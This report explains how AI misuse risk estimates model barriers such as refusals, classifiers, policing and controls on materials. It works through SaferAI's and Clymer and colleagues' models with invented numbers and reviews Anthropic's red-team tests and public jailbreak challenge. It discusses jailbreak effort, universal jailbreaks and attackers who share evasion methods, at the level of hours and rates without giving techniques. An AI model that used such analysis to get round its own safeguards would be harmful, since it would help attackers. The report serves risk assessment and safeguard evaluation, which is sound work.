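# Interdiction, detection and safeguard evasion in estimates of AI misuse risk

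## What the terms for stopping an attacker mean in a misuse risk estimate

A misuse risk estimate quantifies the harm people could deliberately do with the help of an AI system. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. The harms range from fraud and ransomware to biological weapons. AI developers can use these estimates to decide whether to release a system and with what protections, and regulators can use them to set limits on acceptable risk.

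A barrier is anything that can stop, slow or expose an attacker before they cause harm. Safeguards are the barriers controlled by the company that provides the AI system. They include training the system to refuse harmful requests, identity checks, account bans and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the system answers. Outside the company, police and intelligence services look for people who are preparing an attack, and governments and suppliers control the materials and equipment that some attacks need.

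NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute, states that public harm often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which an AI model makes easier. It adds that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than the model does. So an estimate that omits or miscounts barriers outside the AI company can be off by a large factor.

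### Expected harm as a product

SaferAI, an organisation that builds risk models for AI, has published the most explicit version of the calculation. In Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, it has four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The methodology separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each makes because AI can affect them differently. A tool that makes crime look easier or more rewarding draws in more actors, while one that speeds up the work lets each actor attack more often. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), estimates the factors for nine kinds of cyberattack and measures damage in dollars. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates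 for one of these, a ransomware scenario, and disagreed far more about the quantities (how many actors, how much damage) than about the probabilities. Part of this gap arises because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a head count has no upper limit, but the factors other than the chance of success are still the least certain in the product. The report advises against basing decisions on its exact figures yet.

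The barriers belong inside the chance of success. A risk model can give each one a passage probability: the chance that an attempt gets past the barrier, given that it has reached it. The second half of that definition is easy to skip and changes the answer a good deal. The SaferAI cyber models write the chance of completing an attack as a chain (the upright bar reads "given"):

chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

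Each step's probability only needs to be conditioned on success at the previous step, because in these models an attacker who fails at any step fails altogether. An attacker who reaches step 3 must have passed steps 1 and 2.

Multiplying the average pass rates of successive barriers can underestimate the risk, because the people who pass the first barrier are often better than average at passing the second. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 attempts come from trained people, who pass each of two barriers with probability 0.8, and the other 90 come from people who pass each with probability 0.1. Each barrier would let through 17% of all attempts, and 0.17 × 0.17 suggests that about 3 attempts in 100 pass both. The true figure is about 7, because trained people make 8 of the 17 attempts that pass the first barrier, so the second barrier lets 43% of those 17 through. An expert's estimate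 of the share of all would-be attackers who could get hold of the materials is therefore the wrong input, since the calculation needs the share among those who passed the earlier barriers. Multiplying averages can also overestimate the risk, for instance if getting past the first barrier leaves traces that help the police at the second.

A related mistake is to count one barrier twice. Murray and colleagues' methodology leaves out any step whose failures an earlier step already covers. In the cyber models, the step of evading a target's defences sometimes has a probability of 100% because the other steps already account for the chance of staying unnoticed. Similarly, if an analyst uses the historical success rate of plots, and the failures include plots that the police broke up, adding a separate factor for policing counts it twice.

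### Attempts and tries, detection and interdiction

An attempt is one actor's whole effort to cause one particular harm, from planning to outcome. A try is a single effort to get past one barrier, and an attempt may include many tries. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt only if the attacker has spent more than two weeks on it. The difference between attempts and tries matters because tests of safeguards often produce rates per try. A classifier that blocks 99 harmful requests in 100 may stop fewer than 99 attempts in 100, since an attacker can ask again.

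The SaferAI cyber models include a small version of this within a single step. If an attacker has time to try two techniques and their chances of success are independent, his chance of passing the step is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). With a 0.3 chance for each technique, the result is 0.51. If he can use only one of them, his chance is 0.3.

Detection means that someone able to act notices the attacker. Interdiction means that an attempt ends before it does harm, usually because of a detection. The hypothetical provider in Clymer and colleagues' safety case shows how far apart the two can lie. A user who keeps making suspicious requests first loses access for a while, then gets a warning, then a ban, and if the record is bad enough a human reviewer reports him to the authorities. The provider has detected him at the first of these stages. Nobody has interdicted him at any of them, unless the authorities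 act on the report, since a banned user still has his plan, his money and whatever he has already learned. In a risk model the two fit together as

chance of interdiction = chance of detection × chance of being stopped in time, given detection

With invented values of 0.75 and 0.8 the result is 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of attempts running.

Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes a Misuse Chain with three stages: an actor acquires the capabilities he needs, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Refusals, user restrictions and controls on materials all act on the first stage, because the capabilities include inputs that have nothing to do with AI. The paper's example is the control regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention, much of which restricts chemicals and their precursors more than information about them. An arrest made before any harm fits the chain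 less neatly, since the paper treats sanctions as a response to misuse that has already happened. Punishment is also partly meant to deter future attempts, according to the paper, so it still affects a risk estimate by changing the number of attempts in later years.

### Why a refused attacker is not a stopped attacker

The SaferAI chain holds for steps that an attacker cannot do without. Help from an AI system is usually not such a step. Someone whom the safeguards turn away can fall back on search engines, textbooks, accomplices or another AI system, and may succeed anyway, though with a lower probability. With s as the chance of getting past the safeguards,

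chance of success = s × p(with AI) + (1 − s) × p(without AI)

The terms for later barriers, such as policing and controls on materials, then multiply the whole sum, because those barriers apply to attackers whether or not they were refused.

This example uses invented numbers that don't describe a real threat. It assumes 100 attempts a year. The value of p is 0.02 with the AI system and 0.005 without it, and s is 0.3. The chance of not being interdicted is 0.4, and the chance of getting the materials is 0.5.

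| Case | Chance before policing and materials | After × 0.4 × 0.5 | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 0.005 | 0.0010 | 0.10 |
| AI system with safeguards | 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0095 | 0.0019 | 0.19 |
| AI system without safeguards | 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the top row by the damage per success gives the baseline risk, which is the expected harm if the AI system were not available. Uplift is the expected harm with the system minus that baseline. Measured in successes a year, uplift here is 0.30 before safeguards (pre-mitigation) and 0.09 after (post-mitigation), so the safeguards remove 70% of the uplift and about half of the total expected harm.

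An analyst who left out the fallback and just multiplied by s would get 0.12 successes a year instead of 0.19. With stronger safeguards, say s = 0.1, this shortcut gives 0.04, well below the 0.10 expected with no AI at all. This is wrong because safeguards only withhold the AI's help. The full formula equals the baseline plus s times the pre-mitigation uplift, so it gives 0.10 even with perfect safeguards. Controls on materials can reduce the total below that baseline. In this example, halving the chance of getting the materials brings it to 0.095.

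The formula crudely assumes that a refusal does not hinder an attacker and that evasion gives him the model's full help. A real attacker may lose weeks to refusals, or get only a partial answer after evading the safeguards. The formula also uses one p(with AI) for all attackers, although those who get past safeguards may well be more capable. As with the chain, the remedy is to define p(with AI) as the success rate among attackers who got past the safeguards, and p(without AI) as the rate among those who did not.

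An estimate also has to define "without AI". The SaferAI cyber models use a baseline in which attackers have no AI or get negligible benefit from it. In its draft, NIST asks developers to compare a new model with the tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models. NIST's baseline fits a decision about one system better, and it can change the result a lot. If other available systems would give a refused attacker 0.01 instead of 0.005, the baseline in the example rises to 0.20 and the total with safeguards rises to 0.26, but the uplift, which is the part of the risk due to this system, falls from 0.09 to 0.06.

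Some published figures leave out s. The SaferAI cyber report assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because they can circumvent a provider's safeguards or use a modified model whose weights are public. This is equivalent to setting s to 1. The report's uplift estimates are therefore pre-mitigation, and a reader who wants the risk from a safeguarded system has to supply a value for s.

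### Three forms a barrier can take

So far each barrier has been described by a passage probability, which suits a barrier that an attacker either gets past or doesn't, such as a supplier's decision on whether to fill an order.

A model can also represent a barrier as added time. In Clymer and colleagues' model, safeguards delay attackers, who eventually get their answers unless they give up first. Account bans also count as extra hours. The list of safeguards includes reports to the authorities, but the equations have no separate term for an arrest, so the result leaves out any effect of those reports beyond delay.

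The remaining form is the rate at which an attacker is caught during the attempt. This suits policing, because police could catch the attacker at any time during the preparation. If the rate is constant at λ per month and the attempt lasts T months, the chance of staying uncaught is e^(−λT). With an invented rate of 0.1 per month and nine months of preparation, that chance is 0.41, close to the 0.4 in the worked example.

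The choice of form matters because the forms interact. If safeguards add three months to those nine, the attacker's chance of staying uncaught falls to 0.30 because the police have more time, even if the safeguards block nothing permanently. A model that fixes this chance at 0.4 leaves out that effect. It also leaves out the opposite effect, in which an AI system shortens the preparation and gives the police less time.

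Fear of being caught reduces the number of attempts, which is a separate term in the product. If it deterred 20 of the 100 actors in the example, the yearly figure would drop from 0.19 to 0.15 with every passage probability unchanged. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, which simplifies the calculation but leaves out deterrence. It also leaves out people who attempt an attack because of the AI system, and who raise the number of attempts. The SaferAI methodology does have its experts consider these people.

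### Classes of attacker

All of these values depend on who is attacking. Most estimates of catastrophic misuse by individuals assume a novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. For better-equipped attackers, many analysts use a scale of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024 in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, each of which sets an upper limit on the resources available to an operation in that class.

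| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, well-resourced terrorist group |
| OC4 | 100, with state resources | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
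| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

RAND's OC classes describe operations, so even a state's operation is OC1 if the state spends only a few days and $1,000 on it. The SaferAI cyber models also apply the classes to actors, and call someone who would perform operations up to OC3 an OC3 actor. The novice doesn't fit the scale well, because he may have three times the budget of an OC2 operation but less skill than an OC1 operation involves. RAND's definitions also describe skill as expertise in information security, which is a poor guide to who can work in a laboratory.

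RAND rates how feasible each method of theft is for each class of attacker, and these ratings need similar care before anyone turns them into passage probabilities. Each rating describes a single operation by the most capable actor in the class, and it already includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the costs and the risk. A model that also lowers the number of attempts because attackers fear arrest would therefore count some of the deterrence twice.

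## Refusals and classifiers as added time for the attacker

Refusals and classifiers tend to fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, cites developers' own reports that these attacks still worked about half the time when the attacker had ten tries, although the rate had been falling slightly. Added time describes such a barrier better than a single probability of getting through, because that probability depends on how long the attacker is prepared to keep trying. An analyst then has to estimate how many attackers would be willing to spend that time.

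Clymer and colleagues took this approach in their safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below some level. Three of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's short companion piece, explains why they thought the work was needed. Developers could test safeguards, but to set a pass mark they also needed a way to tie a test result to a level of risk. AISI presents the model as one possible way to do this.

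### The model and its symbols

The model calculates post-mitigation uplift. Clymer and colleagues do not specify the type of harm, though some of the supporting evidence they list is about novices developing pathogens.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt, in deaths or money | Experts on the threat |
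| T, with density f(t) | Time an attacker will put into an attempt | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, without the AI system | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the AI system and no safeguards | Experts, using tests of what the system can do |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day with the unsafeguarded system | Experts, using the same tests |
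| E(r) | Total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests | Tests of the safeguards |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with safeguards on | Calculated from the rows above |

The uplift U is a difference between two risks:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success for an average attempt. It averages the chance of success over the lengths of time attackers might spend, weighting each length by the share of attackers who spend that long. The rest of the formula is the product from the previous section, with actors and attempts per actor combined into *a*.

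Clymer and colleagues' equation for R(none) has p_pre where p_none belongs. This is almost certainly a slip, since they define p_none for the case without AI and use it in no other equation. Taken literally, the printed equation would subtract the risk of the unsafeguarded system, so any safeguards that slowed attackers down would produce a negative uplift.

The remaining equation brings in the safeguards:

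p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), for every number of requests r

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards on, he gets the same r answers and has the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. The safeguards therefore move each point on the success curve to the right without changing its height. Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day, the most that novices would benefit from in the paper's safety case. Without safeguards, he makes 180 requests in 60 days. If getting past the safeguards 180 times takes him 40 extra days in total, his chance of success on day 100 is what it would have been on day 60 without them.

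E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards, comes from timing skilled testers as they try to do so and adding time for account bans. How E(r) grows with r matters as well as its size. If every request needs fresh effort, E(r) grows steadily, but if the attacker finds one method that works for every request, E(r) is flat from then on.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. There are 50 attempts a year. An attempt has a 2% chance of success if the attacker spends the time it needs, and no chance otherwise. An attempt needs 200 days without AI and 60 days with the unsafeguarded system, and the safeguards add 40 days. The time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days, so the share willing to spend at least t days is e^(−t/90).

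With a step like this, the integral reduces to 0.02 times the share of attackers willing to spend the time needed. Because 50 × 0.02 = 1, the expected number of successes a year equals that share.

| Case | Days needed | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 200 | 0.108 | none |
| AI system without safeguards | 60 | 0.513 | 0.405 |
| AI system with safeguards | 100 | 0.329 | 0.221 |

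Multiplying the successes by D would give the damage. The safeguards remove 45% of the uplift and 36% of the total expected harm because attackers whose patience runs out between day 60 and day 100 give up before they succeed. Attackers who are patient enough still get all the answers they want.

If the safeguards added 140 days, an attempt with the AI system would take 200 days, the same as without it, and the uplift would be zero. Beyond that point the equations go wrong. With 200 added days an attempt would need 260, the expected number of successes would fall to 0.056, and the uplift would be negative. In reality an attacker who found the AI system slower than doing without it would drop it. The published equations have no such option, so p_post(t) needs a floor: its value should be the larger of the shifted curve and p_none(t). (The floor is slightly too pessimistic, since an attacker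 who loses 30 days to refusals before giving up on the AI then needs 230 days in total.)

The same safeguards also become less adequate as the AI system improves. With an exponential distribution, 40 extra days multiply the number of successes by 0.64 regardless of how long the attempt would otherwise take. If a new model cut the time needed from 60 days to 30, an attempt with safeguards would take 70 days, and the uplift would rise from 0.221 to 0.351 with the safeguards unchanged. Keeping it at 0.221 would require 70 days of delay instead of 40. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues for assuming that, without safeguards, all frontier models will eventually be able to give terrorists meaningful help, so the pre-mitigation curve will probably shift further.

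E(r) is a random variable in the paper because some attackers get past safeguards faster than others, and using only the average delay would understate the risk. Suppose half the attackers find a working method immediately and the other half need 80 days. The mean delay is still 40 days, but there are 0.362 successes a year instead of the 0.329 expected if every attacker took 40 days, and the safeguards remove 37% of the uplift instead of 45%. This happens because the exponential curve is steeper at short times, so the faster attackers add more risk than the slower ones remove.

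### How long attackers are willing to spend

Clymer and colleagues call the distribution of T "willingness to pay", measured in time. This distribution affects the result a great deal. This table repeats the example with other mean values of T.

| Mean willingness | No AI | AI, no safeguards | AI with safeguards | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | below 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 94% |
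| 90 days | 0.108 | 0.513 | 0.329 | 45% |
| 365 days | 0.578 | 0.848 | 0.760 | 33% |

The values of 14 and 90 days are close to some observed averages. Smith's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior*, a 2008 article for the US National Institute of Justice, found that the planning cycle averaged 92 days for international terrorists who attacked in the United States and 14 days for environmental ones. The international average is based on ten incidents. Smith warns that outliers, such as a 1990s plot against New York landmarks that took years to plan, can make these averages misleading.

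Outliers also affect the model's results. If nine in ten attackers are willing to keep trying for 50 days on average and the other tenth for 450, the overall mean is still 90 days, but the patient tenth accounts for 24% of successes without safeguards and 40% with them. An exponential distribution with the same overall mean would miss this because it assumes all attackers give up at the same constant rate.

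Lone attackers are closer to the novice of the safety case, and evidence on them suggests longer periods. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) studied 55 lone-actor terrorists in Europe and North America and found that most elements of planning and preparation began months or even years before the attack or arrest. These durations may be too long for this purpose. The researchers mostly picked cases with rich information about the planning phase, which probably favours slow and visible plots, and they took the earliest likely date when a source gave a range. They call their chart of durations suggestive because the timing data were often missing or of unknown accuracy.

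Even perfect data of this kind would not measure T. A planning cycle is how long an attack took, while T is how long the attacker would have kept trying if he had needed to. Someone who carried out an arson after two weeks might have been willing to spend a year, so planning cycles can understate T. People who lost interest after a month don't appear in a dataset of attacks and arrests, which makes T look longer than it is. Nobody knows the size of either error. The attacks in both studies were mostly shootings, bombings and arson, and there is no strong reason to expect the same patience from someone attempting something much harder.

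The success curves are no easier to estimate. Clymer and colleagues would base them on expert judgement and tests of what the system can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should put more weight on studies with human participants, which measure how much more harm a user could do with a frontier model than with conventional tools. Such studies would give better evidence about p_pre and p_none than tests of the AI system alone. But measuring the whole curve directly would mean following novices for 200 days, so some extrapolation from shorter tasks seems unavoidable.

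### Which way the assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning adjusted to err towards overestimating risk. They don't identify the false ones, and most of the six lower the risk estimate if left uncorrected.

The model counts only attempts that last at least two weeks and assumes that no novice succeeds sooner. If someone could do large-scale harm in ten days, the model would leave out that attempt and its estimate would be too low. This error grows as AI systems get faster. In the worked example, about 14% of attackers give up within two weeks, so strictly they should not be among the 50 attempts. Replacing them with attackers who last longer raises all three figures by 17% and leaves the 45% unchanged.

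The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. That number is too low if the AI system draws people in and too high if safeguards put them off. In the example, a system that raised attempts from 50 to 75 would have an uplift of 0.385 even with its safeguards on, compared with 0.221 if attempts stayed at 50. According to Schuurman and colleagues, most people cannot stay motivated to attack without some sense that they are able to, and some lone attackers may fit their intentions to their capabilities rather than the reverse. A helpful AI system could therefore create attackers, or keep existing ones going for longer, which would also change T. Refusals could have the opposite effect.

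The model treats attempts as independent. This assumption matters little for the expected number of successes, since averages add up whether or not the events are linked, but the estimate will be wrong if one attempt changes the inputs for another. If attackers share what they learn about getting past safeguards, E(r) falls for everyone after the first success and the estimate is too low. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in getting past safeguards, which is an example of such sharing. If a first attack leads governments to tighten their defences, later attempts become harder and the estimate is too high.

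The result depends most on the assumption that the AI system affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. A good assistant might also let a novice do things he could never have done alone, or do more damage when he succeeds. Suppose the AI system doubled the chance of success from 2% to 4% as well as saving time. The uplift with safeguards would be 0.550 instead of 0.221, and 140 days of delay would no longer cancel it, because there would still be 0.217 successes a year against a baseline of 0.108. The equations could include a higher chance of success, since p_pre can be any curve, but an analyst who thinks only about time saved will leave it out. In SaferAI's report on cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues instead model the change in the chance of success. Their "efficacy uplift" is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it, and they estimate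 that the best AI systems at the time raised the chance of success in seven of their nine scenarios. This is probably the better description for a ransomware gang, whose attacks may fail for many reasons besides running out of time.

Counting only time also leaves out money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of prompting that removes a model's refusals across a domain of questions. For some combinations of model and harm it gives only a lower bound of $14,200, less than half of the $30,000 limit for the novice in the safety case. An attacker who pays for a shortcut uses little of the time counted in E(r), so the estimate is too low for anyone with savings. Few lone attackers seem to raise money for an attack, however. Schuurman and colleagues found that 13% took steps to secure extra funds, although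 they had no information for 29%.

Attackers in the model make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer. A real attacker would adapt. If 30 of the 40 days of delay come from a quarter of his requests, and he could find those answers elsewhere in five days, the delay shrinks to 15 days and the safeguards remove only 19% of the uplift. So this assumption makes the risk estimate too low, unless the answers he finds elsewhere are so much worse that they reduce his chance of success.

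The last assumption is that an attacker wants a fixed number of requests a day, Q, and gains nothing from more. If he could use more, he would finish sooner and the estimate would be too low. Clymer and colleagues advise setting Q at an upper bound to be safe. Whether that works depends on what the analyst holds fixed. If an attack needs 180 answers in total, a higher Q shortens the attempt and raises the risk, so the advice is sound. But the equation takes the time curve p_pre(t) as given. For an attack that needs 60 days with the AI system, a higher Q means more requests within those days, a larger E(r), and therefore a lower risk. In the example, 180 requests delay the attacker by 40 days. If the true rate were one request a day instead of three, he would make only 60 requests, the delay would be about 13 days at the same delay per request, and the safeguards would remove 17% of the uplift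 instead of 45%. An upper bound on Q would then understate the risk. If a single evasion method works for every request, E(r) is flat and Q makes no difference.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

The equations describe a steady state, but safeguards can fail suddenly. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps testing after release. If it predicts from the tests that risk will go above the threshold, it has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues used a simulation to check whether responding within a month is fast enough.

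In the simulation, attackers start at random times. After a universal jailbreak appears at a chosen moment, the AI system behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. The simulation repeats this many times and averages the results. With the paper's example settings, risk climbs after the jailbreak, crosses the threshold three months later, and then levels off at a higher rate. Because three months is longer than the developer's one-month response time, the paper concludes that the developer can react in time.

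The one-month figure is admittedly arbitrary. The three-month figure deserves as much suspicion, because it depends on the threshold and on how long an attempt takes. In the worked example, an attempt takes 100 days with safeguards and 60 without. Suppose the attacker makes steady progress, so that 50 days of work with safeguards are worth 30 days without. The expected success rate is then 0.329 a year when the jailbreak appears, 0.411 after 30 days, and 0.513 after 60 days, where it stays. If the threshold is 0.45, risk crosses it after 42 days and a one-month response is just in time. If the threshold is 0.40, risk crosses it after 26 days and the response is too late.

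Like the paper's pseudo-code, this calculation counts a success on the day the attacker's willingness to continue runs out, which makes the increase look slower than it might be. An attacker who was ready after 70 days but would have gone on for 150 counts only on day 150. If attackers struck as soon as they were ready, the yearly totals would be the same, but the timing after a jailbreak would be very different. The success rate in the example would jump immediately to about 0.55, because everyone close to finishing would speed up at once. Whether attackers would speed up that much near the end depends on how much of the final work an AI system can help with.

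The pseudo-code also contains an apparent error in the opposite direction. For an attempt already under way, it counts the progress made before the jailbreak twice, so an attacker whose chance of success had reached 1% would have 2% the moment the jailbreak appeared. If the program behind the published result does the same, it overstates how quickly risk rises, and the true delay under the paper's assumptions is longer than three months.

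The simulation also holds the number and spacing of attempts fixed. A jailbreak that made the news could bring a burst of new attempts, which would shorten the delay.

Another problem with comparing three months to one is that the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month starts when it notices that risk is rising. If a jailbreak circulates for ten weeks before the developer hears of it, a one-month response misses the three-month deadline. To notice early, the developer in the safety case pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they are cheap enough for a novice. AI Frontiers argues that the current arrangements for disclosing jailbreaks are broken and should follow the norms that cybersecurity researchers use for reporting software flaws.

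### Harms that need few requests or little time

Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is difficult to make where an attacker can do significant harm with few requests. At the example's rate of 40 days for 180 requests, each request takes the attacker a little over five hours. If an attack needed only five requests and the other work still took 60 days, then by the equation the safeguards would add about one day and remove less than 2% of the uplift. Safeguards would help here only if they imposed a large fixed delay. If finding any way past them took 40 days regardless of the number of requests, five requests would take as long as 180.

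Harms that can be carried out quickly are a separate difficulty. In the steady-progress example, risk reaches its new level 60 days after the jailbreak, because an attempt with the unsafeguarded system takes 60 days. For a harm that takes three days, the developer would have about three days to respond. Clymer and colleagues accept that their one-month response would be too slow in such a case and leave it as an open problem. The two-week minimum for an attempt would exclude this harm from the estimate anyway, so a developer who applied the risk model to quick cyberattacks could get a reassuring estimate unrelated to the actual danger.

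They also discuss harms that can be caused in dozens of ways. E(r) depends on a set of test requests that represents what attackers would ask, and that set is hard to write for such harms. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy to get help with, or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that task, attackers probably can't get help with the others. This is reasonable, but someone has to show that the chosen task is among the easiest to get help with.

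### How much caution to build in

The authors call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommend caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The estimate that safeguards remove 45% of the uplift is more trustworthy than the model's absolute figures. The number of attempts, the damage per success and the 2% chance of success cancel out of that share, so it depends only on the three durations and on how patient attackers are. The absolute figures depend on all of these parameters, and the developer has to compare an absolute figure with the threshold.

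Making every input conservative does not solve this. In the worked example, the uplift rises from 0.22 to 0.62 if three inputs are each made more cautious by a factor of two: 100 attempts a year instead of 50, a mean willingness of 180 days instead of 90, and a delay of 20 days instead of 40. If the threshold were 0.3, the developer would have to hold back a system that it believed to be comfortably safe. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burden AI companies for no reason. They name reliable evaluations that don't depend on heavy caution as an important area for future work.

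An expert who assumes capable attackers in order to be cautious can make the AI system look safer. This assumption raises p_none, which makes the world look more dangerous but lowers the uplift, because more of the harm would have happened without the AI system. In the example, if an attempt without AI needed 150 days instead of 200, the baseline would rise from 0.108 to 0.189 and the uplift with safeguards would fall from 0.221 to 0.140.

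## How the effort of getting past safeguards is measured

Most inputs to the delay model come from expert judgement, but a developer can run a safeguard evaluation to measure E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer recruits people to try to defeat the safeguards (a red team), gives them a list of harmful requests, and records how many they get answered and how long they take. Clymer and colleagues set out a full design for such a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several sets of results, though none of its tests follows that design completely.

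### Requests, grades, hours and testers

Experts on the threat write the requests, which should represent what an attacker would ask. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), some questions are easier to get answered than others, so a set of unusually hard questions makes the safeguards look better than they are against an attacker who needs only the easier ones answered. Anthropic's public test used eight questions, but the company expects a non-expert attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so an analyst has to extrapolate most of the curve. The measured hours will also be too high if the developer tuned its safeguards on the same questions.

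In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unrestricted model's. These grades are more informative than a count of refusals, but adding them up assumes that ten answers graded 0.3 help an attacker as much as three full answers. He may in fact be unable to do anything with ten fragments. He may also be able to find the missing parts in a textbook, in which case the grades understate the help he got.

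Plotting requests fulfilled against hours spent gives one curve for each tester. Testers may take the requests in any order and will probably start with the easy ones, so a test that stops early can make the average time per request look shorter than it would be over the whole set. In the main test, the developer adds the time a ban would have taken instead of banning testers, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time searching and the results become erratic.

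Clymer and colleagues want testers who are on average more competent than a novice attacker, have at least comparable resources, and earn enough to keep trying. The testers' job is to push the estimated risk as high as they can. Skilled testers make the estimate cautious, but badly paid ones may give up long before a determined attacker would, and the hours they spend are then a poor measure of the effort needed to get past the safeguards. If the red team tests a stand-in for the safeguards that the developer will deploy, the stand-in must be no stronger than the real ones, or the test will overstate how well they work.

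### The 2025 tests of Anthropic's classifiers

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues published a test of an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic later reported that 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and that none found a universal jailbreak that got answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions. Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50.

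The 50-hour figure covers only the people who succeeded. If each of the other 335 spent ten hours before giving up (an invented figure), the challenge took about 3,550 hours in total, or nearly 890 hours per success. Neither 50 nor 890 hours measures the effort a typical attacker would need, because most would never have succeeded. The distinction also affects how well a red team is paid. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and calculated that this comes to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. Under the ten-hour assumption, a tester who doesn't know whether he will succeed can expect about $29 an hour, which is $26,000 divided by 890 hours.

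The public challenge also gives some indication of the shape of E(r). After answering seven questions, the successful testers still needed at least three hours of active work for the eighth. If every later request took three hours, the 180 requests in the previous section's example would take 540 hours, or 68 eight-hour days, though practice would presumably reduce the time per request. If the method, once found, worked for every request, the total would be about 50 hours, or six days. The 40 days assumed in that example lie between these figures, and eight questions are too few to show which is closer to the truth.

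Anthropic scored answers by counting the details that the unrestricted model often includes. Averaged over the eight questions, the passing jailbreak answers scored about 69% of what the unrestricted model scored. Anthropic thinks much of the shortfall arose because testers moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so it shouldn't all be credited to the classifiers. A real attacker might keep going. On one question the passing jailbreak answers scored higher than the unrestricted model, 4.8 against 4.4, probably because their average leaves out every answer that failed. A separate internal Anthropic study of how much one jailbroken model helped its users also supports the view that jailbreaks degrade answers.

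Other features of the challenge bias the measured hours in opposite directions. Testers got feedback from the grader, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of it. A real attacker has no grader and may not know whether an answer is correct, so he would need more effort. On the other hand, the classifiers that Anthropic put into production in May 2025 were smaller than the ones in the test and were set to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust for that reason. It also expected jailbreakers to adapt to classifiers, which were still uncommon when it ran the tests.

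### Why a small red team misjudges a large public

A test that ends without a universal jailbreak puts only a loose limit on how hard one is to find. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−λH). When λ is 1 in 1,000 and H is 3,000, that chance is 5%, so finding none in 3,000 hours is still just about compatible with a true average of 1,000 hours per jailbreak.

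After release, far more people can search for jailbreaks. If each searcher needs 3,000 hours on average and 1,000 people search independently, their combined rate is 1,000/3,000 jailbreaks per hour, or one every three hours. The first success still takes about 3,000 hours of total effort, but each person has spent only about three. If the true average is 1,000 hours, the first success comes after about one hour each.

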